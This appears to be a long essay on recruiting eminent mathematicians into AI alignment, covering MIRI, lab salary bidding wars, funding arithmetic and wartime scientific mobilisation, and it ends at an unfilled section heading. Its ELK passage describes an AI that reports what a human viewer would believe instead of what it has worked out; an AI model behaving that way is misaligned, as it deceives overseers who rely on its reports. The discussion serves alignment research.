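MIRI ran the longest organised attempt to bring mathematicians into alignment. From late 2012 it invited mathematicians and computer scientists to workshops lasting about a week. The first produced a draft paper on how a formal system could assign probabilities to statements about its own beliefs. The mathematical physicist John Baez attended the sixth in December 2013 and wrote about it on his blog, then continued his own research. MIRI had more success recruiting younger people. It hired several who had recently finished or left graduate programmes in mathematics, including Scott Garrabrant from UCLA and Andrew Critch from Berkeley.

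Their most admired result is logical induction, which Garrabrant, Critch, Benson-Tilsen and two others published in 2016. It assigns sensible probabilities to mathematical claims that nobody has yet proved or refuted, such as that a very distant digit of pi is a 7. The method treats the probabilities as market prices and sets them so that no trader using a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. The algorithm is far too slow to use, but it showed that assigning such probabilities is possible in principle.

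Outside judges disagreed about the value of this research. In 2016 Open Philanthropy had experts review some of MIRI's earlier papers. It summarised their view by comparing the output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. It still gave MIRI $500,000. A year later it awarded MIRI $3.75 million over three years, partly because a machine learning researcher it respected had been very impressed by logical induction.

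At the end of 2020 Nate Soares, then MIRI's director, wrote that the main research effort it had begun in 2017 had largely failed. By early 2024 MIRI's leaders thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time, and the institute turned mainly to campaigning for an international halt. Critch and Benson-Tilsen, who had worked on the same theorem at MIRI, now favor different approaches. Critch has co-founded the Mathematical AI Safety Institute with Tsimerman and favors recruiting theorists, while Benson-Tilsen argues for creating abler ones through enhancement.

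MIRI's experience is evidence that able mathematicians can work on alignment for years without solving it. MIRI had hardly any famous mathematicians, so its experience doesn't show what they would have done.

### The ELK prize

The Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded in 2021, published a problem called eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) and offered prizes of $5,000 to $50,000 for promising approaches.

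Suppose an AI guards a diamond in a vault, and its owner watches through a camera. A thief could take the diamond and stick a photograph of it in front of the lens. The AI's predictions might take the photograph into account even though the owner sees nothing wrong. We want to train the AI to answer truthfully when asked whether the diamond is still there. But people can reward only the answers that look right to them, so an AI that reports what a human viewer would believe scores just as well in training as one that reports what it has worked out. A solution would have to reward only the AI that reports what it has worked out.

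The judges tried to describe a situation in which each proposed method would fail, so they didn't have to decide whether anyone had solved alignment. They gave prizes for proposals that survived the obvious counterexamples or suggested something new. By the deadline in February 2022 they had received 197 proposals. They awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. Christiano and his colleague Mark Xu then sorted the winning ideas into groups and explained how each could still fail.

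The contest cost about as much as funding one Colbourn fellow for three weeks. It didn't solve the problem or attract any famous mathematicians, but it did find people such as Sam Marks, a doctoral student in mathematics at Harvard who won $20,000 and later did alignment research at Anthropic. Christiano's team could judge the entries because it had spent months making the question precise, and somebody would have to repeat that work for every new contest.

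### The Alignment Project

The UK's AI Security Institute has tried to interest established academics in alignment without asking them to change jobs. In July 2025 it announced the Alignment Project, which had £15 million from governments, companies and charities and offered grants of up to £1 million and access to computing power. By February 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft had joined, the fund had grown to £27 million, and the first 60 projects, in eight countries, had received grants. Those grants average less than £450,000, since some of the fund is for later rounds.

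The organisers looked beyond machine learning to fields such as complexity theory, game theory and cognitive science, and published lists of problems for newcomers. The lists address Aaronson's difficulty in finding something to work on. Recruiting from these fields also lets academics use the skills they already have, so the pivot penalty should be smaller. The risk is that money changes how researchers describe their projects more than what they publish, as it did in the European and American health programmes. A game theorist, for example, might continue the same research and add a paragraph about AI to the application. The first grants are less than a year old, so it is too early to compare the published work with the applications.

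The institute has also recruited well. Geoffrey Irving, its former research director, co-wrote the original proposal for safety through debate. In *Reflections on AISI*, he describes leaving DeepMind for the institute in December 2023 and calls it his favourite job to date. He mentions how seriously his colleagues took AI, and a civil service salary can't have been what attracted him. He is leaving for family reasons and plans to start a non-profit that does alignment research.

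### The unknowns who shaped the field

When Aaronson joined OpenAI, he remarked that he was following in the footsteps of his own student. Christiano had taken his course at MIT, and his course project grew into a joint paper on quantum money, a form of cash that physics would make impossible to forge. He began a doctorate in quantum computing, worked on AI safety part-time and then switched completely. Most of alignment's other influential researchers also had little reputation when they began:

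| Researcher | Position on entering the field | Best-known contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Self-taught writer, about 20 | Argued that alignment was a serious problem |
| Paul Christiano | Mathematics and computing student | Training from human preferences, debate, ELK |
| Chris Olah | Programmer without a degree | Traced individual steps of computation inside neural networks |
| Jan Leike | Doctoral student in AI theory | Training from human preferences |
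| Evan Hubinger | Undergraduate | Explained how a trained system could acquire goals of its own |

The table is weaker evidence than it looks for seeking the next Christiano over paying Terence Tao. Until about 2015 hardly any established scientist would work on AI safety, so the early contributors were young and unknown. To compare the two groups, we would need to know how many people of each kind entered the field. Suppose 2,000 unknown researchers had tried and ten had done important work, while 20 famous ones had tried and one had succeeded. The table would list mostly unknown researchers, even though the famous ones had been ten times as likely to succeed.

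Christiano had won a silver medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and Aaronson considered him one of the best undergraduates he worked with in nine years at MIT. A recruiter who checked the olympiad results and asked a few professors could have found him at 20, long before he had a reputation.

The famous cases have the opposite bias. We know about Russell, Bengio, Hinton, Barak and Aaronson because they accepted and they or their employers announced it. Nobody has published a list of the eminent people who said no, or who tried alignment for six months and quietly gave up. Company researchers also do some of their work in secret, which could hide successes or failures.

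None of the five is known to have moved into AI safety mainly for money. This fits the advice Yudkowsky received, that people this eminent work on what interests them. But nobody offered Russell or Bengio $5 million a year to change subject, so we can't tell from their cases whether such an offer would have persuaded others.

### When safety recruits strengthen the competition

Colbourn most feared that his fellows would drift into capabilities research, and the history of the AI companies gives some reason for that fear. DeepMind's founders met their first major investor, Peter Thiel, through a conference that Yudkowsky's institute organised. In 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that Yudkowsky had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI and had done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else. Altman may have been teasing an opponent, but Yudkowsky's warnings did interest many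 people in building AGI.

Safety funding also helped OpenAI. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave it $30 million, hoping to influence its approach to safety. Dario Amodei, a physicist by training, had helped Christiano and others start a safety group there, and he then oversaw much of the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3. He left at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic with several former colleagues in 2021. The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation* describes Anthropic as OpenAI's biggest competitor and notes the irony that former safety researchers created it.

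People disagree about whether this did harm. Anthropic publishes a great deal of alignment research, including Olah's, and its founders argue that careful people should be among those developing the most advanced AI. Critics reply that adding a second strong company sped up the race. Aaronson's *Why am I not terrified of AI?* describes friends making the same complaint about OpenAI, asking how he could defend a company that had drawn Google into a race. He answered that his own job was to make its products safer.

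Safety work isn't always easy to separate from work that helps build more capable models. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) announces that he is leaving a major safety funder to help design the character of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. A better character may make the model safer, but it will probably also attract more customers, whose payments help fund the training of the next model.

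A funder can't estimate this risk well from a few stories, but even a small chance of a large setback can cancel the benefit of recruitment. If nine out of ten recruits each advance safety by one unit and the tenth sets it back by nine, the net gain is zero. The risk is greatest when the recruit works at a company that builds frontier models, and smaller for a theorist who stays at a university and proves theorems about debate.

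### What Tao and other mathematicians are doing

Tao, whom people have wanted to recruit since at least 2021, has become deeply involved with AI but has not turned to alignment. He joined the UCLA team that is building a research partner for mathematicians and co-founded the SAIR Foundation. The foundation mainly aims to speed up science with AI, but it also promises, in *SAIR Arrives With AI for Science* (2026), to apply the scientific method to the "design, evaluation, and governance of AI". That is the nearest he has come to AI safety, though at the foundation's opening conference, which was on research, he spoke about machine assistance in mathematics.

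Lately Tao has been more worried about mathematics itself. He argues that a proof succeeds when somebody can give a talk about it and take questions, not merely when a computer has verified it (*Stanford symposium brings together Fields medalists and AI researchers*, The Stanford Daily, 2026). By autumn, after OpenAI had released hundreds of results, he was describing himself as on a war footing and doing very little mathematics (Bumiller, *Why one of the world’s greatest mathematicians is on a ‘war footing’*). In October he told an audience at Caltech that optimising blindly for problem-solving was now "actively harmful" to the subject (*As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask*, The Indian Express). Anyone recruiting him for alignment today would be competing with a cause he already considers urgent.

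AI's success makes it easier for other mathematicians to switch to alignment, because they give up much less if they expect to lose their research field within a few years. Tsimerman once said that if anyone proved the general form of the Zilber–Pink conjecture, his main area of research would disappear and everyone working on it would have to find new problems. QbitAI's *新晋菲尔兹奖得主，当天宣布加入OpenAI* (2026) quotes this along with his remark that the profession will not survive in its present form. It also reports that one of his students, now at Anthropic, had just used an AI model to disprove the 87-year-old Jacobian conjecture in a single night.

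Tsimerman's announcement still drew harsh criticism, according to Spektrum's *Zukunft der Mathematik*. The Columbia mathematician Peter Woit wrote in *Requiem for a Field?* that OpenAI pays far more than even the best academic jobs, and that competition loses its appeal when AI agents join in. Tsimerman had himself chosen alignment problems to work on before he dropped the OpenAI plan. He told Globes that he wanted to find out how to understand what AI systems are doing, make them get along with one another and with us, and prove that they aren't secretly plotting.

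Most mathematicians who move into AI seem to choose work other than safety. Ken Ono, a prominent number theorist, left the University of Virginia in late 2025 for Axiom Math, a start-up that builds AI systems to do mathematics. Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician and former Microsoft vice-president, works on OpenAI's models and speaks about their problem-solving. In October 2026 the Fields medallist Shing-Tung Yau helped launch an alliance of eight Chinese institutions to develop AI for mathematics. The alliance hopes to bring together more than 1,000 scientists, which would be more than twice the size of the alignment field.

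## What do the AI companies' bidding wars do to the price of recruitment?

In 2022, when Colbourn drafted his plan, $5 million for a year's work sounded eccentric. In the summer of 2025, Meta reportedly agreed to pay a 24-year-old AI researcher up to $250 million over four years. That is up to $62.5 million a year, more than twelve times Colbourn's rate.

Pay in AI had been rising for a decade before the much larger offers of 2025. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* reports that DeepMind's staff cost about $345,000 each when Google bought the company in 2014, and that the highest pay in the field had reached about $500,000 by 2017.

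### Meta's offers

Meta's Llama 4 models had disappointed people that spring, and Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, decided to hire researchers who could do better. Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a supplier of training data, and put Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new superintelligence laboratory. Zuckerberg reportedly kept a list of the people he wanted to hire.

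The first figures to circulate were fairly close to Colbourn's. In June, Deedy Das, a venture capitalist whose firm had invested in Anthropic, wrote that Zuckerberg was personally negotiating cash pay of more than $10 million a year, and that several researchers had turned Meta down for OpenAI or Anthropic (Fortune, 2025). Days later, Sam Altman claimed that Meta was offering his staff $100 million signing bonuses and said he was glad that none of OpenAI's best people had accepted, according to Quartz's *Sam Altman says Meta is dangling $100 million signing bonuses*.

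Altman had a reason to choose a high number, since it made the people who stayed look loyal. Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, told employees that Altman was being dishonest, and that very large offers existed only for a few leadership jobs and were not simple cash bonuses. Lucas Beyer, who moved from OpenAI to Meta with two colleagues, denied receiving a $100 million bonus. Wired then reported packages of up to $300 million over four years, with more than $100 million in the first year, and at least ten such offers to OpenAI staff. Meta disputed that figure too (The Decoder, 2025).

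These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because someone whose shares pay out $100 million in the first year can truthfully deny having received a $100 million signing bonus. But Altman's boast soon stopped being true. Before the end of June, Meta had hired four more researchers from OpenAI who had worked on its main models, and one of their former colleagues called their departure a "huge loss".

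### Deitke and Tulloch

Matt Deitke was 24 and had recently helped found a start-up called Vercept when Meta offered him about $125 million in shares and cash over four years, according to a New York Times report that The Star reprinted as *AI researchers are negotiating US$250mil pay packages. Just like NBA stars* (2025). He declined because he preferred to stay with his company. Zuckerberg then met him and doubled the offer, with perhaps $100 million of it in the first year. Deitke asked his peers for advice and accepted.

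Andrew Tulloch co-founded Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up run by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati. The Wall Street Journal, as quoted by Boss Hunting, reported that Zuckerberg offered him a package worth up to $1.5 billion over at least six years if he earned the top bonuses and Meta's shares did extraordinarily well. Tulloch refused but joined Meta a few months later, on terms that are not public.

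| Reported offer | Who reported it | What the people involved have said |
|---|---|---|
| Over $10 million a year in cash | Das, an investor | He gave no names |
| $100 million signing bonuses | Altman, a competitor | Meta denied the bonuses but admitted to some very large packages |
| Up to $300 million over four years | Wired, from unnamed sources | Meta disputed the figure |
| Deitke: up to $250 million over four years | The New York Times, from two unnamed sources | Deitke confirmed that he had joined |
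| Tulloch: up to $1.5 billion over six years or more | The Wall Street Journal, from unnamed sources | Meta called the description "inaccurate and ridiculous" |

We can therefore be sure that these people moved and fairly sure that some of them received tens of millions of dollars a year. The exact sums are hearsay, and the largest depend on share prices that nobody could predict.

Neither man's first answer was final. A mathematician who turns down a fellowship might also accept a better offer, or the same offer a few months later. It is hard to say how much the money mattered, though, because Deitke also got a personal meeting with one of the most powerful people in the industry.

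### How long the recruits stayed

By September 2026, Andrew Tulloch was leaving Meta after less than a year, though he had not announced it himself. Albergotti (2026) reports in *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* that he had delayed his departure until the company launched its new family of models, and that his reasons were unclear. Some of Meta's other expensive recruits also left quickly, several of them for OpenAI, according to Xataka's *Dario Amodei construyó Anthropic alrededor de una misión*. Fried (2026) reports in *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz* that Metz, a well-known researcher, left Thinking Machines for OpenAI at the start of 2026 and had joined Meta by August.

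Others stayed, including Daniel Gross, whom Meta hired in 2025 and who was a vice-president there in November 2026. Meta was still paying large sums for leading researchers at that time.

A year of Tulloch's work may have been enough to help Meta finish a model. An alignment funder would have to wait longer, since the physicists who made great discoveries in biology took six or seven years to do so. A recruit who comes for a high salary can leave for a higher one long before then.

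The offers make Colbourn's proposal look less strange, because they show that some excellent researchers will change employer for a great deal of money. They also make it harder to carry out, because a charity that wants someone with experience of large AI models now has to compete with companies that can pay one person more than the charity's whole annual budget. Even the start-up Thinking Machines kept losing researchers after raising an unprecedented amount of money, partly because small laboratories can't match the pay at the largest companies (Fortune, 2026).

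### What alignment researchers earn

Most alignment researchers earn far less than Deitke. In August 2026 Anthropic advertised base salaries of $320,000–405,000 for staff software engineers (Fore 2026, *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires*). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says the company assigns each recruit a level and doesn't negotiate, so its alignment researchers at similar levels probably earn similar salaries.

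| Job | Approximate annual pay |
|---|---|
| Deitke's reported package at Meta | Up to $62.5 million |
| Many AI jobs at Meta, 2025 | $1–1.4 million, including shares |
| Staff software engineer at Anthropic, 2026 | $320,000–405,000, plus shares |
| Researcher at METR, a non-profit that tests AI models | $260,000–410,000 |
| Theorist at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit | $150,000–400,000 |
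| Researcher at the UK's AI Security Institute | £65,000–145,000 ($90,000–190,000) |
| Full professor of computer science in the US | Around $200,000 for nine months |
| Postdoctoral researcher in the US | $60,000–90,000 |

The figures for the two non-profits and the British institute come from job advertisements of the past few years, and current offers may be higher. Still, a charity can probably hire a good theorist for the $250,000 that Colbourn's reader asked for. It would have more trouble hiring an experimenter for that, because an experimenter might earn four or five times as much at Meta.

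Shares make the gap much wider for people who joined a successful company early. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026. At the initial price, the average employee's stake was worth more than $40 million, and an estimated 598 employees besides the founders had more than $100 million each, according to Fore (2026), in *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why*. That is about one in nine of its 5,300 staff. The average is a poor guide to a typical employee's stake, because the earliest employees hold so much. A charity competing for a new graduate doesn't have to match it either, because someone who joins Anthropic now receives shares at today's price and has missed the rise that made earlier recruits rich.

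### The break-even ratio

A fund of $100 million could pay for 20 years of work at $5 million a year, or 400 years at $250,000, which is why Colbourn's fellow has to be worth 20 ordinary researchers. More generally, if a star costs *S* a year, an ordinary researcher costs *R*, and the star keeps a fraction *e* of their effectiveness after changing field, the star must originally have been worth

*S* / (*R* × *e*)

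ordinary researchers. With *e* at one half, the ratio is 40. In the first year after a distant move, when *e* may be only a sixth to a third, it is between 60 and 120.

Pay is only part of what a researcher costs. Everyone also needs an office, a computer and some of a manager's time, and experimenters need a lot of computing power. Adding the same amount to both salaries brings the ratio down:

| Star's annual pay | Star keeps full effectiveness | Star keeps half | Star keeps half, and each researcher has $250,000 of other costs |
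|---|---|---|---|
| $1.2 million | 5 | 10 | 6 |
| $5 million | 20 | 40 | 21 |
| $62.5 million | 250 | 500 | 251 |

If each researcher needs $1 million of computing a year, a star who is paid $5 million and stays in the same field has to be worth only about five ordinary researchers to justify the salary. High salaries therefore make more sense for experimenters than for theorists, who need little besides time, but recruiters have mostly proposed them for mathematicians.

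The calculation also assumes that a funder could hire 400 ordinary researchers. That would double the present field, and there are too few mentors to train them. Suppose only 100 competent candidates are available this year. Hiring them all would cost $25 million, so the funder may as well spend the other $75 million on 15 stars. A funder with plenty of money can reasonably hire people who would be a bad bargain for a poorer one.

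Meta's highest offer would be hard to justify on the same basis. Even if researchers' output varies widely (σ = 1.5 in the earlier table), a researcher in the top 1 in 10,000 produces 132 times the average, about half of what Deitke's reported pay would require. Meta can afford him because his work applies to an enormous investment in data centres. If a company spends $100 billion on data centres and one researcher's idea makes them 1% more productive, the idea is worth $1 billion. Benjamin Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, reasons similarly in the interview transcript *Anthropic's Benjamin Mann*, saying he is fairly sure the $100 million offers were real because of the effect one person can have.

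Meta's spending is only partial evidence that researchers are as unequal as their pay. On the reported figures, Meta pays its stars about fifty times as much as many of its other AI staff, and it knows more about their work than any charity would. But some of that money buys things of no use to an alignment funder. A researcher from OpenAI knows which experiments OpenAI has already tried, and hiring that person slows a competitor down. A famous recruit may also persuade others to follow, which would help a charity too.

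### Are mathematicians affected?

Everyone named in these reports already worked on AI. Meta wanted people who had trained large models, and a number theorist would need years of preparation to do that. This should make mathematicians cheaper compared with other possible recruits. For many ordinary AI jobs, Meta paid roughly three and a half times the $330,000 or so that Tsimerman's institute might be able to spend on each theorist.

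The difference could shrink. 新智元's *Anthropic CEO急了* (2026) lists several academics Anthropic has hired who are known for work outside machine learning. They include Jelani Nelson, who headed Berkeley's computer science division and studies the theory of algorithms, and the Stanford economist Chad Jones, who joined while on leave. Jones's arrangement resembles the sabbatical Colbourn had in mind. Tsimerman first chose OpenAI.

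AI companies probably compete hardest for mathematicians who are already curious about AI, who are also the ones alignment recruiters should most want. A geometer who has never thought about AI is less likely to have an offer from a company, but also less likely to accept one from a charity. The main alternative for such people is still a professorship, which offers modest pay but more freedom.

The bidding may also change what mathematicians consider a generous offer. Someone who has read that a 24-year-old received $250 million may find $5 million less impressive than they would have in 2022, even though no company would pay that much for their skills.

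### Have people refused more money for the sake of safety?

A charity could pay less than a company if enough researchers cared about its purpose. In 2025 Amodei claimed that many Anthropic employees had refused Meta's offers, and that some "wouldn't even talk to Mark Zuckerberg". He also said he had not raised anyone's pay to keep them (Burleigh, 2025, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says his employees are refusing Zuckerberg’s $100 million*). Mann explained the refusals by saying that the best outcome at Meta was making money, while the best at Anthropic was helping humanity to flourish. He didn't blame anyone who accepted, since people's circumstances differ.

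A few people did accept Meta's offers. TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* names two engineers, Joel Pobar and Anton Bakhtin, who reportedly left Anthropic for Meta.

Amodei and Mann both have an interest in describing their colleagues as idealists. The refusals also cost less than they seemed to. Investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion early in 2025 and $183 billion by September. After the public sale it was worth about $1.35 trillion, 22 times the first figure. An employee with $4.6 million of shares in early 2025 could have had close to $100 million after the sale, less dilution from later share issues. Some of those who stayed may have foreseen part of this. They cared about safety, perhaps very much, but we can't tell from their decision how much they would have given up for it.

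Staff turnover is also weak evidence. *Meta is trying to win the AI race with money* (Field, 2025) cites an analysis by the investment firm SignalFire, which found that 80% of Anthropic's recruits were still there after two years, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. SignalFire collected these figures before Meta's hiring spree began, so they don't measure resistance to very large offers. And Google DeepMind, which belongs to one of the world's biggest advertising businesses, kept almost as high a share of its recruits as Anthropic, whose founders left OpenAI to concentrate on safety.

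SignalFire also found that engineers were eight times as likely to move from OpenAI to Anthropic as in the other direction. This could reflect a preference for safety or for the company whose shares had more room to rise.

Field's interviews suggest that people refuse money for ordinary reasons too. One engineer turned down a job at Meta because he had heard its staff worked around the clock, and he didn't want to give up his free time for a few hundred thousand dollars. Another source estimated that at least a few hundred top researchers and engineers were "post-money", meaning they could already afford to retire and would work only for leaders and plans they believed in.

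Better evidence comes from people who expected to lose money and had no well-paid alternative. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 because he no longer trusted it to behave responsibly as it approached AGI. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected this to cost him shares worth about $1.7 million, most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later let him keep them. Geoffrey Irving's move from Google DeepMind to the British civil service must also have meant a large pay cut. These cases show that some capable people will accept much less money for work they consider important, but not how common such people are, because those who considered leaving and stayed are rarely reported on.

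The biologists in Stern's study gave up roughly a quarter of their pay for scientific freedom. A researcher who could earn $1.2 million at Meta and takes $250,000 from a charity gives up almost four-fifths. Someone willing to do that is likely to care about alignment already, so a recruiter will seldom get this discount from brilliant people who have no interest in the subject.

Higher pay may also be changing who applies to the companies. By August 2026 Amodei was questioning whether newer employees had come for the right reasons, according to Axios' *Anthropic candidates face blunt money question* (2026). Anthropic had begun asking candidates how they would feel if it gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its shares became worthless. One candidate admitted he would not be happy. The question is not a very good test, since most people can guess the desired answer, and some applicants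 pay more than $4,000 for interview coaching.

### Shares, and the new donors

Companies usually hand over shares in stages, which keeps researchers from leaving. A researcher due $8 million over four years loses $2 million for every year they leave early. A charity that wanted to hire them would have to replace that money or wait until they had received their shares. Anthropic's IPO added another delay, because many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*.

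After that, the same shares could make recruitment easier. An engineer with $40 million in the bank can take a non-profit job that pays $150,000 or nothing, and many of Anthropic's engineers already know a good deal about alignment. Some may instead retire or start companies.

They could also pay for other people's research. Anthropic's seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, which came to $112 billion at the initial share price, and the company plans to put 5% of its shares into a charitable fund. More than 60 current and former employees have pledged at least a tenth of their income to charity, according to a Financial Times count reported in Dagens PS's *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet*. The founders can withdraw their promises, and the total depends on the share price, which fell below its starting level within a week and then rose to 26%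 above it.

If the founders spent 1% of the $112 billion on alignment researchers, it would pay for 224 researcher-years at $5 million a year, or nearly 4,500 at $250,000, which is enough to pay today's field for eleven years. Nobody has promised this, and much of the money may go to global health or animal welfare. Still, while Colbourn could not find a sponsor for a two-week retreat, the next person with such a plan will be able to ask several hundred very rich AI employees.

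More money won't buy much more research if donors use it to compete for the same few hundred people. Existing alignment researchers would be paid more, and some would move between non-profits. The money would do more good if it brought in mathematicians and other theorists from outside AI, or trained students, because companies are not yet bidding as heavily for them. Donors who made their fortunes at Anthropic might also hesitate to fund research that could embarrass it, at least while most of their wealth is in its shares.

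## Does wartime mobilisation show that elite scientists can be redirected?

During the Second World War, the United States and Britain moved thousands of scientists to new problems, often within months, and paid most of them about what they had earned before. No alignment funder has tried anything on that scale, so the war is the best available test of whether elite scientists will drop their own research for something more urgent.

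### Vannevar Bush's network

In June 1940, as France was falling, the engineer Vannevar Bush asked President Roosevelt for authority to put civilian scientists to work on weapons. Bush ran the Carnegie Institution of Washington, and his main allies ran MIT, Harvard and the National Academy of Sciences. Roosevelt approved the plan at once, and a year later he expanded Bush's committee into the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD).

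According to Gross and Sampat's *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* (2022), the founders of the US Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) began by recruiting people they knew. They also surveyed universities to find out who worked where and with what equipment. By October 1941, two months before the attack on Pearl Harbor, OSRD research had involved 78% of the country's top physicists and 52% of its top chemists.

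OSRD could review a project within a week, and researchers usually began work before anyone had signed a contract. Each contract named a problem and a date for the final report but let the researcher choose the method.

A wartime *Time* profile of Bush reported that his 6,000 top scientists received their normal laboratory salaries, with no bonuses or royalties. Most of OSRD's division leaders were volunteers, according to *Organizing Crisis Innovation* (Gross and Sampat, 2020), and OSRD's contracts followed a rule of "no gain, no loss". *Time* put OSRD's spending at $135 million a year, or $22,500 per top scientist (roughly $380,000 in 2022 dollars). That money also had to cover assistants, equipment and overheads. Colbourn would have paid each fellow thirteen times that $380,000 in salary alone.

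Companies bargained harder, and several refused to sign contracts that let the government decide who would own their inventions. OSRD eventually gave the companies the first right to patent.

### The Radiation Laboratory

In September 1940 a British mission brought the cavity magnetron to the United States. The device produced short radio waves powerful enough for compact, precise radar, and Bush's committee set up a laboratory at MIT to develop it. Ernest Lawrence, a Nobel laureate in physics, declined to run the laboratory but used his contacts to recruit its staff, according to Wikipedia's *MIT Radiation Laboratory*. He looked mainly for nuclear physicists who had learned high-frequency techniques by building particle accelerators. The laboratory's organisers recruited much of its core staff at a physics conference at MIT that autumn, as MIT Lincoln Laboratory recounts.

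The laboratory began research on 10 November 1940 with 20 to 30 physicists, who were testing radar sets on its roof by January. It eventually employed nearly 4,000 people and supported work on more than 100 radar systems.

Many recruits followed someone they trusted. Gerald Tape, a young physicist at Cornell, recalls in ETHW's *Oral-History:Gerald F. Tape* that his eminent colleague Robert Bacher visited the laboratory around Christmas 1940 and decided to join. Tape knew nothing about radar but followed in early 1942. Conscription also helped recruitment. Louis Moose had a low draft number, and his draft board had found him a job designing electrical conduits for a battleship. He says in ETHW's *Oral-History:Louis F. Moose* that the laboratory sounded "much more intriguing".

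### Los Alamos

Robert Oppenheimer had more trouble recruiting for the laboratory that would design the atomic bomb. He began by taking a group of physicists from Princeton without telling the head of their project, who complained to James Conant, the president of Harvard and one of Bush's deputies. Conant then worked out a procedure (Nuclear Museum, *University Partners*, 2014). He first got permission from the head of the physicist's department or laboratory, and then Oppenheimer approached the physicist. If the physicist hesitated, Conant or General Leslie Groves, who commanded the Manhattan Project, wrote to say how important the sacrifice was for the war.

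Even so, Oppenheimer reported in January 1943 that only Bacher had agreed to come. Isidor Rabi, who helped run the radar laboratory, would act only as a consultant. He thought radar mattered more to the war, and he disliked the idea of a bomb as the culmination of three centuries of physics. Bacher's acceptance was also his resignation, effective if the Army ever put the scientists under military command.

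The Princeton group was easier to persuade because the government had just closed its project. The group's leader, Robert Wilson, remembered it as "a research team without a problem", and its members signed up together. Mathematicians who expect AI to solve the problems they work on may soon be in a similar position.

Los Alamos paid academics their old monthly salary for twelve months a year instead of ten. It hired technicians at market rates, so some technicians earned more than the scientists. The laboratory opened in the spring of 1943, grew to a few thousand staff, and tested a bomb 27 months after opening. It accounted for about 4% of the Manhattan Project's budget of roughly $2 billion. Most of the rest went on factories to produce uranium and plutonium.

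### Bletchley Park

Britain's codebreakers started recruiting before the war. In 1938 Alastair Denniston, who ran the government's cipher school, began visiting Oxford and Cambridge to find what he called "men of the professor type". He relied on dons who had broken codes in the First World War and could recommend colleagues. The Treasury allowed him to pay £600 a year, within the range of university salaries. The mathematician Alan Turing took a short course and reported to Bletchley Park the day after Britain declared war. Another Cambridge mathematician, Gordon Welchman, brought in friends and former students, including some of the country's best chess players.

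By early 1940 the codebreakers were reading some messages encrypted with Enigma, the main German cipher machine. In October 1941 Turing, Welchman and two colleagues wrote to Winston Churchill that they were desperately short of clerks and typists. Churchill told his staff to give them whatever they needed. By 1945 nearly 9,000 people worked at Bletchley. About three-quarters of them were women, and only a small minority were academics.

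Respected colleagues approached wartime scientists, employers gave them leave, and the government confirmed that the work was urgent. The government also settled disputes between projects that wanted the same person. A stranger writing to Terence Tao today has none of this support, and nobody has the authority to decide whether a researcher should go to OpenAI or to a charity.

### What wartime research left behind

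Gross and Sampat (2023), in *America, Jump-Started*, asked what OSRD's money did to the places that received it. They collected records of all 2,254 contracts they could find in its archives and matched the resulting inventions to American patents. They then divided the country into clusters, each consisting of one field of technology in one county, and fitted the equation

ln(patents) = cluster effect + year effect + β × ln(OSRD share)

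The OSRD share is the fraction of a cluster's patents from 1941 to 1948 that OSRD funded. The coefficient β can differ from year to year. The cluster effect removes permanent differences between clusters, and the year effect removes national trends.

Clusters with large and small OSRD shares grew at the same rate before 1940 but diverged after the war. Gross and Sampat report that doubling the share was associated with 20% more patents by 1960 and 30% more by 1970. They seem to read these percentages directly from β, as they do in the notes to one of their tables. If β was 0.3 in 1970, doubling the share actually raised patenting by 2^0.3 − 1, or about 23%.

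Most of the later patents didn't cite OSRD's inventions or come from its contractors. New companies had started in these clusters, and others had moved in. The growth occurred only in the 5% of counties that had been most inventive before the war, and it was about twice as large where there was a leading university. A funder who wants an alignment programme to outlast its first grants might therefore do better to build on an existing research centre than to start one somewhere remote.

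The study compares places, so some of the growth in the favoured clusters may be invention that would otherwise have happened elsewhere. It also can't separate the famous scientists' contribution from that of the money, buildings and assistants.

### Chemists who fled the Nazis

A study of refugees comes closer to isolating the effect of the people themselves. The Nazi government began dismissing Jewish academics in 1933, and many of them went to the United States. *German Jewish émigrés and US invention* (Moser, Voena and Waldinger, 2014) compared American patenting in the refugees' fields of chemistry with patenting in the fields of other German chemists. Patenting rose by 31% in the refugees' fields. It remained high into the 1950s, according to NBER's *German-Jewish Émigrés and Innovation in the United States* (2014).

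Refugees may have chosen fields that were about to grow in America anyway. The economists therefore repeated the analysis using the fields dismissed chemists had worked in before 1933, when they could not have been choosing fields for their prospects in America. Patenting in those fields still increased substantially.

The refugees had this effect mainly by drawing new researchers into their fields, rather than by making existing inventors more productive. This is encouraging for alignment, which could grow if a respected mathematician attracted others. But the chemists kept their subject when they changed country, so they arrived as experts. A geometer who moves to alignment may attract students just as easily but have little to teach them.

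Moser and colleagues studied chemists because chemists patent their work. *German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention*, their brief for the Cato Institute, explains that the work of refugee physicists, including those on the Manhattan Project, is hard to measure because much of it was secret. Several of the leading physicists at Los Alamos were refugees, among them Hans Bethe, who had lost his post in Germany. They had personal reasons to fear a German bomb, and a salary could not have given them that motivation.

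### Is alignment like radar or like penicillin?

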